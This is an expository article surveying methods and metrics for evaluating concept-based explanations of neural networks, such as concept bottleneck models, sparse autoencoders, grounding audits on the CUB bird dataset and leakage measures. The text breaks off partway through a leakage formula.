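# Evaluating concept-based explanations: accuracy, completeness, faithfulness, robustness and human interpretability

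## Concept-based explanations and the claims they make

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision in terms of ideas people can name. When a model labels a photograph "duck", the explanation might be that the bird has webbed feet and a flat bill. When a model grades a knee X-ray as severe arthritis, the explanation might be that the joint space is narrow and the bone has a spur. Researchers call such ideas concepts, and they use the word broadly. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds: attributes people define in advance, such as "beak"; unnamed clusters of similar images that form inside a network; typical examples, or parts of examples, from the training data; and phrases from a written description of a class.

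The approach grew out of dissatisfaction with heatmaps, an older kind of explanation that colours the pixels that most influence the output. A heatmap shows where those pixels are, but not what about them mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a man on the moon that a standard image classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap highlights part of the picture but does not explain the error. The paper's method traced the mistake to the concepts "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear while clearing snow. If that is right, the classifier had learned the usual surroundings of shovels along with the shovels.

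### From input to representation to output

A neural network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative results with zero. Each later layer does much the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces one number per class. The network outputs the class with the highest number. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs agree with the labels on the training photographs, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute.

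The numbers at an intermediate layer are its activations, and together they make up the network's internal representation of the photograph. A list of 512 activations is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, and most of the methods below treat it that way. We can split the network at any layer and write it as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps the input x to its representation and g maps that representation to the output.

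A model's activations are not labelled with human concepts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe interpretation as a translation, a function from the model's space, whose axes are pixels and neurons, to a human space, whose axes are concepts. They expect the translation to be imperfect. It may fail for some of what goes on in the model, and it will certainly not cover every human concept.

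*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It describes the various methods as ways of computing this number from h(x), the representation at the cut between h and g. The number is the concept score, and some methods put it on another scale, which makes no difference here. An explanation's concept set contains all the concepts it may use.

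### Three families of methods

One family starts from a concept that the analyst already has in mind. Suppose she wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. She collects photographs of striped things, perhaps thirty of them from a search engine, and a second set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at some layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, is a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the internal representation that stands for the concept. She can then compute how fast the zebra output changes when the activations of a photograph move a little way along the CAV v. This rate is the directional derivative ∇g(h(x)) · v, where g is here the output for "zebra" alone.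 A positive value means that moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the zebra output for that photograph. Kim and colleagues condense the values for a whole class into one number, the TCAV score. None of this requires retraining the network. One weakness is that the procedure yields a CAV even for a set of random images. Kim and colleagues therefore relearn each CAV many times, typically 500, and keep only the concepts whose results are consistent across the runs.

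An analyst who uses CAVs has to think of the concepts to test, and may miss the right one. A second family of methods discovers concepts without labels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ACE algorithm, which cuts photographs of one class into segments at three resolutions, runs every segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. It then discards outliers and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. For the class "basketball", players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. CRAFT uses square crops instead of segments and replaces the grouping with a factorisation. It stacks the activations of many crops into a matrix A and looks for two smaller non-negative matrices such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains. A crop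 can therefore contain several concepts, whereas ACE assigns each segment to exactly one group.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong to the same family and are now common in work on language models. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as b + Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and lack of sparsity in z. *Towards monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of these could not be seen in the activations of single neurons. SAEs are closely related to ACE and CRAFT. *A Holistic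 Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recasts concept extraction as a single problem, dictionary learning, and according to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the unsupervised methods differ only in the constraints they place on the factorisation. In all of these methods, a person or another model labels each concept after it has been extracted, by looking at the inputs that score highest on it.

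The third family builds the concepts into the model. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the first part predicts a score for each concept in a fixed set, and the second part predicts the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design for modern networks, using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and 36,369 data points from knee X-rays with ten clinical findings. Training a CBM requires concept labels as well as class labels, but a user can then correct individual concept scores. A radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that score, and the model recomputes the grade.

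A plain bottleneck loses accuracy when the concept set leaves out something the label depends on. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022) includes a test on photographs of faces with 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts, which can distinguish at most 64 classes. The paper's concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. For each input, the network computes a vector c⁺ for "present", a vector c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. The user can still read p as the concept score and intervene by changing it, say, from 0.1 to 1. But the network predicts the label from the mixed vectors, which can carry much more information than p.

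The choice between discovered and built-in concepts depends partly on how much labelling people can do. Sinha and Zhang (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that human annotation gives control over what the concepts mean but requires an enormous amount of labelling, while learning concepts without annotation scales easily but leaves users to work out what the concepts mean.

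### Two claims in every explanation

An explanation such as "webbed feet: 0.9, therefore duck" makes two claims, whichever method produced it. The first is that the score reflects the named concept in the input, meaning that it is high because the photograph shows webbed feet. The second is that the output depends on the score, meaning that a lower score for webbed feet would have made "duck" less likely. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

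With a CAV, the first claim assumes that the linear classifier learned the intended concept and not something else the example photographs share. Kim and colleagues show how easily a CAV can pick up other features. They learned a CAV from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the three pictures closest to "CEO" were pinstripes. The second claim depends on the directional derivative, and a good CAV is not enough to establish it, because a representation may contain plenty of information about stripes that the rest of the network never uses.

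A discovered concept has a score before it has a name, so the first claim is a guess about what the score responds to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the description of an SAE feature as a hypothesis about either which inputs activate the feature or what the feature contributes to the output. Evidence for one does not settle the other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore uses separate evaluations for the input side and the output side. Fel and colleagues warn that, for images, the concepts that make sense to a person looking at the crops may not be the ones the classifier relies on, and that a sensible-looking concept can lead the person to stop checking.

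CBMs do better on the second claim, because the label depends on the input only through the concept scores. But this doesn't establish what the scores themselves respond to. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the validation photographs contain the same correlations. For CEMs, the second claim also holds less strictly, because the label depends on whole vectors but the user sees only the probabilities.

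"Depends" here refers to the model, not the world. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling goes along with arthritis of the knee without causing it. A model may use its score for swelling to predict the grade, and correcting that score may improve the prediction, although reducing the swelling in an actual knee would not change the arthritis. The second claim is then true, because it is only about the model, but the usual evidence for it is weak. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that concept-based methods typically establish correlations, and that causal claims need further evidence, such as the measured effect of removing a concept from the representation.

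### Five properties

Researchers have proposed many ways to check such explanations, most of which test one of five properties. Concept accuracy is how well the concept scores agree with labels that record whether the concept is present, so it bears on the first claim. Completeness is how much of the model's prediction one can recover from the concept scores alone, so it bears on whether the second claim, taken over the whole concept set, leaves anything out. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computes, in particular whether the output depends on the scores as the explanation implies. Robustness is how stable the scores and the importance assigned to them are under changes that should not affect the explanation, such as faint noise in the photograph or a fresh set of example images. Human interpretability is how well people can tell what concept a score stands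 for and use the explanation to predict the model's output.

The list of requirements for concept-based explanations has grown since 2019, when Ghorbani and colleagues required concepts to be meaningful, coherent and important for the prediction, and described these three requirements as a starting point.

### An invented example

An invented example, used throughout, shows what each measurement detects. There are 100 photographs, 50 of ducks and 50 of sparrows. All the ducks and none of the sparrows have webbed feet, and 48 of the ducks and 3 of the sparrows are on water. The model is a CBM with a single concept, "webbed feet". The concept's score is 1 when the photograph shows water and 0 otherwise, and the model outputs "duck" for a score of 1 and "sparrow" for a score of 0.

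| Photographs | Number | Webbed feet | Water | "Webbed feet" score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks on water | 48 | yes | yes | 1 | duck |
| Ducks away from water | 2 | yes | no | 0 | sparrow |
| Sparrows on water | 3 | no | yes | 1 | duck |
| Sparrows away from water | 47 | no | no | 0 | sparrow |

The second claim is entirely true of this model, since the output is just the score renamed. The first is false, because the score responds to ponds and not at all to feet. Yet a person who reads "webbed feet: 1, therefore duck" under a picture of a duck on a pond has no reason to object. The proportions are also realistic. When Ghorbani and colleagues examined 50 training photographs of basketball to find out why jerseys mattered so much, they found a jersey in 48 of them.

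### The complaint about separate measurement

In *ConceptSMILE* (July 2026), Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues propose an audit for concept-based explanations and try it on retinal images. They complain that evaluation in the field is fragmented, because researchers have metrics for concept accuracy, completeness, faithfulness, robustness and human interpretability but often apply them separately rather than in a unified audit. Barez and colleagues also find incompatible metrics across mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations. People use both SAEs and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) to steer models, but researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, and steering vectors by how far the behaviour changes. Mollapour and colleagues support their complaint about concept-based explanations with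 a single reference, to work on completeness that Yeh and colleagues published in 2020, so it needs a closer look.

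## Concept accuracy and visual grounding

If a dataset has concept labels, evaluators can check concept scores directly against them. The usual method converts each score to a yes or no with a threshold, often 0.5, and compares the result with the label. Concept accuracy is the share of all photograph-concept pairs in which the two match. Task accuracy is the share of photographs for which the final output, such as the species, is correct.

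In the duck example the two are the same, because the output is the "webbed feet" score under another name. That score is correct for the 48 ducks on water and the 47 sparrows away from it, so concept accuracy is 95%.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the concept is rare. If 2 birds in 100 have a hooked bill, a score that is always 0 is 98% accurate. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of photographs with the concept that get a positive answer). The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The score that is always 0 has an F1 of 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random photograph with the concept gets a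 higher score than a random photograph without it, with ties counting as half, so a constant score gets 0.5. The duck model gets 0.95 on both F1 and AUROC.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because rare concepts do not distort it. But AUROC can barely change when the score and the labels stop describing the same thing. If 20 of 1,000 photographs show a concept and a score classifies every photograph correctly, deleting half of the 20 positive labels at random lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99% and AUROC from 1 to 0.995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran this test on 18 metrics, along with a second test that adds extra labels. Only F1, average precision, correlation, cosine similarity and intersection over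 union (the overlap of the two sets divided by their union) passed both.

High task accuracy does not imply good concept scores either. Debole and colleagues trained CBMs to predict gender from celebrity photographs using 39 concepts. A CBM trained on human concept labels reached an F1 of 0.95 on the final label and a concept AUROC of 0.75. A label-free CBM, which takes its concept labels from a vision-language model, did better on the final label (0.99) but much worse on the concepts (0.41). An AUROC below 0.5 should mean the scores tend to rank photographs backwards. Many models in the study have such values, so the ordering of the models is probably more reliable than the numbers.

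### Grounding

Suppose a model scores 100 photographs of ducks and sparrows for the concept "webbed feet" with 95% accuracy. Painting over the feet changes none of the scores, but painting over the water changes 51 of them from 1 to 0. The scores are not visually grounded, because they do not depend on what a person would recognise as webbed feet. F1 and AUROC would not reveal this, since both are calculated only from scores and labels.

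Sinha and Zhang point out that ordinary CBM training has no signal that ties a concept to a particular area of the image.

### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Most of the evidence on grounding comes from CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. For each photograph, a single crowdworker recorded which of 312 attributes it showed and how certain each judgement was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues replaced these per-image labels with class-level labels, which mark an attribute as present in every photograph of a species if most of that species' photographs had it. They then dropped the attributes that few species had, which left 112.

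In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that crowdworkers' labels and class-level labels agree on only about 82% of pairs. Keeping only the most certain judgements discards nearly half of the pairs and raises agreement to just 84%, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of disagreement. Some labels differ because part of the bird is hidden, such as a tail behind a branch. Others differ because males and females of one species can look different, and the majority vote leaves out the less common plumage. Crowdworkers also make mistakes, such as describing a bird's body when only its head is in the picture. In about 65% of the disagreements, the crowdworker saw an attribute that the class-level label rules out.

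Even 82% is generous, because it includes pairs where both sets record an attribute as absent. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 attributes, using only photographs where the class-level label was "present", and found that the crowdworker agreed in 57.5% of cases.

Class-level labels also let a model reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and outputting the attributes listed for it, without examining each attribute in the image. Saralajew and colleagues measured 94.8% for a standard CBM and 94.9% for a CEM on class-level labels. A model that reported exactly what the crowdworkers saw would get about 82%. The crowdworkers are sometimes wrong, so a careful model might do somewhat better, but scores near 95% suggest that the models predict the typical attributes of the species more than those of the bird in the picture.

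Testing on per-image labels does not expose the shortcut, at least on CUB. A lookup table would be right about 82% of the time, and no model in the audit did better. The CBM trained on class-level labels scored 81.1% against the per-image labels, slightly more than the 80.2% of a CBM trained on those labels. Saralajew and colleagues take the cross-over results as a sign that both sets of labels capture the same attributes. They may be right, but a model that recognised only the species would produce much the same numbers. The CBM trained on per-image labels had an AUROC of only 0.64, so much of its 80% accuracy probably comes from attributes that most birds lack.

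### How much the concepts say about the species

If the concept scores contained only what the labels record, there would be a limit to how accurately they could predict the species. To estimate that limit, Saralajew and colleagues trained logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees on the true per-image labels, without the photographs. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. The standard CBM reached 72.6% with class-level labels and 58.2% with per-image labels, and the CEM reached 76.9% and 67.5%, respectively.

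The gap does not prove that the models use illegitimate information. Saralajew and colleagues call 37% the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no answer discards visual detail. For example, a label records only that a bird's breast is brown, while a model can register how brown it is. Training on thousands of noisy labels can also average out their errors, so a legitimate concept score may be more informative than any one crowdworker's answer.

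### Four ways in for species information

Saralajew and colleagues then looked for the design choices that let species information into the concept scores. They considered four.

One choice is the receptive field, the part of the image that a feature depends on. In ResNet50, a standard image network, it covers most or all of the image, so a score for "yellow wing" can depend on the head or the background. In BagNet-33, each feature depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Another choice is whether all concepts share one feature vector or each has its own.

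A standard CBM computes the score for concept i as the dot product wᵢ · g = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g‖ cos θᵢ, where g is the feature vector, wᵢ is the concept's weight vector and θᵢ is the angle between them. A longer g therefore raises every score whose cosine is positive, even if its direction stays the same. In joint training, errors in the species prediction also adjust the concept scores.

To measure the species information, the researchers froze each variant's concept scores and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from those scores alone. All the variants below use class-level labels and take only the cosine as the score.

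| Network | Feature vectors | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | one per concept | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet-33 | one per concept | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | one per concept | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | one per concept | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
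| BagNet-33 | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-33 | one per concept | jointly with species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting the features to patches of 33 pixels lowers the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%, by far the largest effect of any constraint. Some of the lost information may have been legitimate, since a small patch cannot show the shape of a bird or the whole pattern of a wing. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that switching networks may change more than the receptive field.

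Joint training gives a cleaner comparison because the network stays the same. It makes the probe more accurate at predicting the species from the concept scores (55%, up from 43%), but lowers concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

The results for the other two choices are less clear. Sharing a feature vector was supposed to let species information in, but the variants with shared vectors carry less of it. The researchers suggest that, with cosine scoring, one vector cannot point towards several concepts at once, so all the scores get worse. The grid does not test vector length. In a separate experiment on a standard CBM, length accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores, and fixing all lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% while barely changing concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that length carries species information. It can't be the only carrier, though,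 because the ResNet50 variants in the table also ignore length and still support species accuracy of 65% and 72%.

The researchers interpret the most constrained variant's 43% as roughly what the annotations support. This is weak evidence because they don't state the limits of the reference band, and they also count the 25% from the same design trained on per-image labels as within it. The design's concept accuracy on class-level labels is still 90%, well above the 82% it would get by reporting what the crowdworkers saw, which suggests that even small patches reveal the species.

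### Where the evidence comes from

With BagNet-33, a researcher can trace a concept score back to the patch that produced it. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts in each photograph, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the patch lay near the right part. They counted a hit when the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the part's marked position. They included only cases where the concept was present, the annotator was fairly certain, the part was visible and the model had predicted the concept, so the results exclude false positives.

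| Part the concept names | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on class-level labels relies mostly on the head, whatever the concept. Heads help distinguish species, and class-level labels are the same for every image of a species, so a model that can identify the species can predict the tail colour without using the tail. With per-image labels, the evidence shifts towards the parts the concepts describe, and the ratio of head hits to body hits falls from 4.4 to 1.3.

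Per-image labels do not solve the problem. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so the results for tails and legs are no better than those of a randomly chosen point. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch lay closer to the right part. It did in 52% of cases with class-level labels and 57% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

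A patch near the wing still doesn't prove that the score depends on the wing, so the audit also includes a deletion test. The researchers blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far the score fell, using random areas and unrelated parts as controls. For the BagNet-33 model with class-level labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.44 on average. Blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08, and blurring an unrelated part by about 0.28. This suggests that the scores depend on the bird, but only partly on the named part. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the corresponding concepts by 0.14.

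The CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 when the researchers blurred the relevant part and by 0.031 when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of it. This can happen because the CEM predicts species from the concept vectors as well as the scores, a form of leakage. However, the small drop in scores may understate the blur's effect, because probabilities near 0 or 1 move very little even when the evidence behind them weakens considerably.

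### Tests on other models

Saralajew and colleagues did not apply either test to a standard CBM, whose features have no location to trace. Earlier studies tested such models with cruder tools. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) drew a heatmap for each concept, put a box of 90 by 90 pixels around its peak and checked whether the box contained the right part of the bird. For standard CBMs built on eight different networks, the box contained the right part in 12% to 26% of cases, although the models named the species correctly 77% to 82% of the time. The box covers 16% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for such networks. The method inherits any errors in the heatmaps, but the researchers also give an example that doesn't use heatmaps. When they removed a bird's head from a picture, the predicted probability of "grey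 forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) compares the effect of masking the part a concept refers to with the effect of masking a different part. On CUB, masking the relevant part changed a standard CBM's score by 0.113 on average, and masking another part changed it by 0.107. For a CEM, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034.

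Label-free CBMs behave similarly. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, blacked out the area that contained a concept and found that two such models kept 87% and 90% of the score. Their own model, which they trained to use the correct image region, still kept 79%. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were actually in the picture. The model that kept 90% of the score did better on this test than the one that kept 87% (68% against 45%), even though it was worse at locating the concepts.

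Masks and blurs produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, so a model may respond to the damage itself. Bader and colleagues avoided this by using an image generator to make 38,400 realistic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute 94% of the time. A standard CBM with 96.7% concept accuracy on CUB detected it in 41% of the pictures and correctly reported the original attribute as gone in only 52%. The average of the two figures is 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model was a CEM, which detected the new attribute in 46% of the pictures and reported the original as gone in 87%, although its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81%. Bader and colleagues also trained four kinds of CBM with both sets of labels. Per-image labels lowered the detection rate for three of them and raised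 it for the fourth only from 5.8% to 6.1%.

The standard CBMs seem to have inferred the crown from the rest of the bird. Some of the failures may be due to the pictures being synthetic, but Bader and colleagues used only species that an ordinary bird classifier had recognised without error in generated pictures, so the generator's style did not seriously hinder that classifier.

### What accuracy can establish

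Accuracy is much better evidence of grounding when nothing else in the picture predicts the concept. If half of the ducks and half of the sparrows had been on water, the score that responds to water would have matched the labels for webbed feet in only 50 of the 100 photographs, making it clear that the score does not detect feet. Such a test requires per-image labels, because class-level labels cannot vary within a species. It also requires the concept to be independent of everything else in the scene. Independence from the other concepts in the set would not have helped here, because water was not one of them.

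Raman and colleagues prove a bound for the opposite case, in which concepts predict one another. Suppose a model predicts some concepts perfectly, and s of them are clues that each predict a further concept with an error of at most α. If each clue is present with probability at least β, some predictor can infer the further concept from the known ones alone with an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. The last term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, each present in 30% of pictures and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%, so a predictor could be about 92% accurate about the feet without using that part of the picture.

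The same researchers also built a data set of triangles and squares in which the shape at each position is independent of the others. Their models reached 100% concept accuracy. Once the training data contained half of the possible combinations, swapping the other shapes changed a concept's score by only about 0.06. But the most damaging changes the researchers could find to pixels outside the relevant shape moved the score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. So even in this favourable setting, accuracy is evidence of grounding only for pictures like those in the test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) offers synthetic data sets with controllable concepts, and warns that a good result on them is no evidence that a model is safe to use.

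The accuracy of a discovered concept is undefined until someone names the concept and labels examples of it. Increasingly, another model does the labelling. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that a multimodal language model matched 74% of the human labels on CUB when given one photograph at a time, and 69% when given a grid. The human labels are noisy, so the true figures could be higher. Label quality also varies with the subject. In the study by Debole and colleagues, the best labeller for CUB had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, but no labeller had a precision above 0.32 on simple computer-drawn shapes.

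When the test labels come from a model, concept accuracy measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes. If the same model also supplied the training labels, a CBM can score well by reproducing those mistakes. Bader and colleagues tested six vision-language models of the kind that label-free CBMs rely on, using their images of altered birds. The models picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 92% for people. In 18% to 27% of cases, they chose the attribute the species normally has, which was no longer in the picture.

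## Completeness and leakage

Concept accuracy treats concepts one at a time. Every score can match its label while the set as a whole leaves out something the model relies on, and an explanation built from that set then misses part of the decision. In 2020 Yeh and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much it misses. They look for the function that best predicts the label from the concept scores alone, and compare its accuracy with the model's:

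completeness = (Aₛ − A₀) / (Aₘ − A₀)

Aₛ is the accuracy of that function, Aₘ is the accuracy of the model and A₀ is the accuracy of guessing. A completeness of 0 means that predictions from the scores are no more accurate than guessing, and 1 means that they are as accurate as the model's.

In the duck example, guessing the species is right 50% of the time, while the model is right 95% of the time, and so is a prediction made from its one score alone. Completeness is therefore (0.95 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 1, even though the only concept in the explanation has the wrong name.

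The formula compares only overall accuracy, so a function that was right as often as the model, but on different photographs, would also score 1, even though it would explain none of the model's mistakes.

Yeh and colleagues also divide the completeness among the concepts. Their ConceptSHAP score is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group has earned together. One takes every order in which the concepts could join the set, notes how much completeness rises when concept i joins, and averages the rises. With m concepts, and η(S) for the completeness of a subset S, this is

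sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where S runs over all subsets without i. Suppose the explanation of the duck model also listed "water", with the same scores. Whichever concept joined first would raise completeness from 0 to 1 and the other would add nothing, so each would get 0.5. These shares describe the function that reads the scores, and the network itself may use the concepts differently.

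### The function that reads the scores

The completeness score of a set of concepts depends on the type of function used to predict the model's output from them. Suppose a model is always right, its explanation has two concept scores, each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and a bird is a duck when exactly one of the scores is 1. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, which gives a completeness of (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A small neural network gets all four right, which gives a completeness of 1.

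*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on three synthetic datasets. The true concept labels determined the task label exactly, but by a non-linear rule, so a linear classifier using them reached only 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy. When the classifier could learn the rule but some concepts were removed, accuracy was 79%, 75% and 66%. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether concepts are missing or the classifier is too simple.

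A powerful reader creates the opposite problem. If we choose 512 random directions in a representation with 512 activations, each score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the 512 sums are almost always enough to recover all the activations. Completeness is then 1, even though none of the directions represents a meaningful concept.

An even easier way to increase completeness is to give the final layer extra numbers that stand for no concept. A hybrid CBM does this through a residual channel. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained one on the CUB bird photographs with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations, and it identified 73.3% of the birds correctly. An independent CBM with the same 22 concepts reached 47.6%. Its final layer learns from the true concept labels instead of the predicted concept scores, so it cannot learn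 to use any extra information in those scores.

If the named scores carry about the same information in both models, the hybrid's 22 concepts have a completeness of roughly (0.476 − 0.005)/(0.733 − 0.005) = 0.65. Completeness rises to 1 if the unnamed activations are counted as part of the explanation.

### How a score can hold more than its concept

Leakage is the reverse problem, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they represent. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 both count as "webbed feet present", so a network can use 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another without reducing concept accuracy.

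*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training of a CBM does not prevent leakage. Training penalises a score that fails to predict its concept, but not one that also contains other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole photograph. Training also penalises errors in the final label, so keeping any extra information that helps predict the label reduces the penalty.

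### Impurity scores

One place to look for leakage is in what each score reveals about the other concepts. Some of this is legitimate, because concepts go together in the world, and a true label for "webbed feet" already says something about the bill. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, therefore use the true labels as their reference. For every pair of concepts i and j, they train a small network to predict the label of j from the score for i, and enter its AUROC in a matrix π(ĉ, c). They fill a second matrix, π(c, c), by predicting the label of j from the label of i. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) is the distance between the two:

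OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

Here k is the number of concepts, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An OIS of 0 means the scores predict the concepts exactly as well as the labels do, and the maximum is 1.

To test the OIS, the researchers generated scores for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each score is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. In the impure version, a score's exact position within its range encodes the other four concepts, so all five can be read from any one score. The OIS was 4.7% for the pure scores and 22.6% for the impure ones, while older measures of how well a representation separates its factors barely differed between the two.

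Still, an OIS of 22.6% is low for scores that contain full information about the other concepts. In this data, a true label predicts another concept with an AUROC of about 0.58. A perfect predictor using the impure scores would reach 1, which would put the OIS near 75%. The small networks evidently found only part of the hidden information, so the OIS, like completeness, depends on the model used to make predictions from the scores.

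Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) is meant to catch this. For each concept, one sets aside its "niche", meaning all the scores whose correlation with the concept's label exceeds a threshold β, and trains a classifier to predict the concept from the remaining scores. If NIᵢ(β) is the AUROC of that classifier for concept i, then

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σᵢ NIᵢ(β) dβ

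A value of 0.5 means the remaining scores contain no information about the concepts, and 1 means they contain all of it. Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract the information that the true labels would give, so correlated concepts can raise it even if the scores are pure. In the test with made-up scores, the NIS was 66% for the pure version and 72% for the impure one.

The duck model has only one concept, webbed feet. Its score for this concept predicts the true label with an AUROC of 0.95, and the label predicts itself with an AUROC of 1, so the OIS is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. This value reflects the five wrong scores and would be the same if those errors had nothing to do with water. Adding "water" as a second concept, with a perfect score, would lower the OIS to 0.07. The webbed-feet score predicts water perfectly, but the true label for webbed feet already predicts water with an AUROC of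 0.95.

Raman and colleagues found the same limitation in their experiments with triangles and squares. Both impurity scores were low for networks whose concept scores depended on the wrong part of the image, because both measures compare concept scores only with labels. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both to measure leakage.

### Leakage in bits

Neither impurity score covers information about the task label, which Parisini and colleagues consider the main form of leakage. They measure it with entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and with equal numbers of ducks and sparrows the entropy of the species is 1 bit. The mutual information I(a; b) is the part of the uncertainty about b that goes away when one learns a. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

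CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

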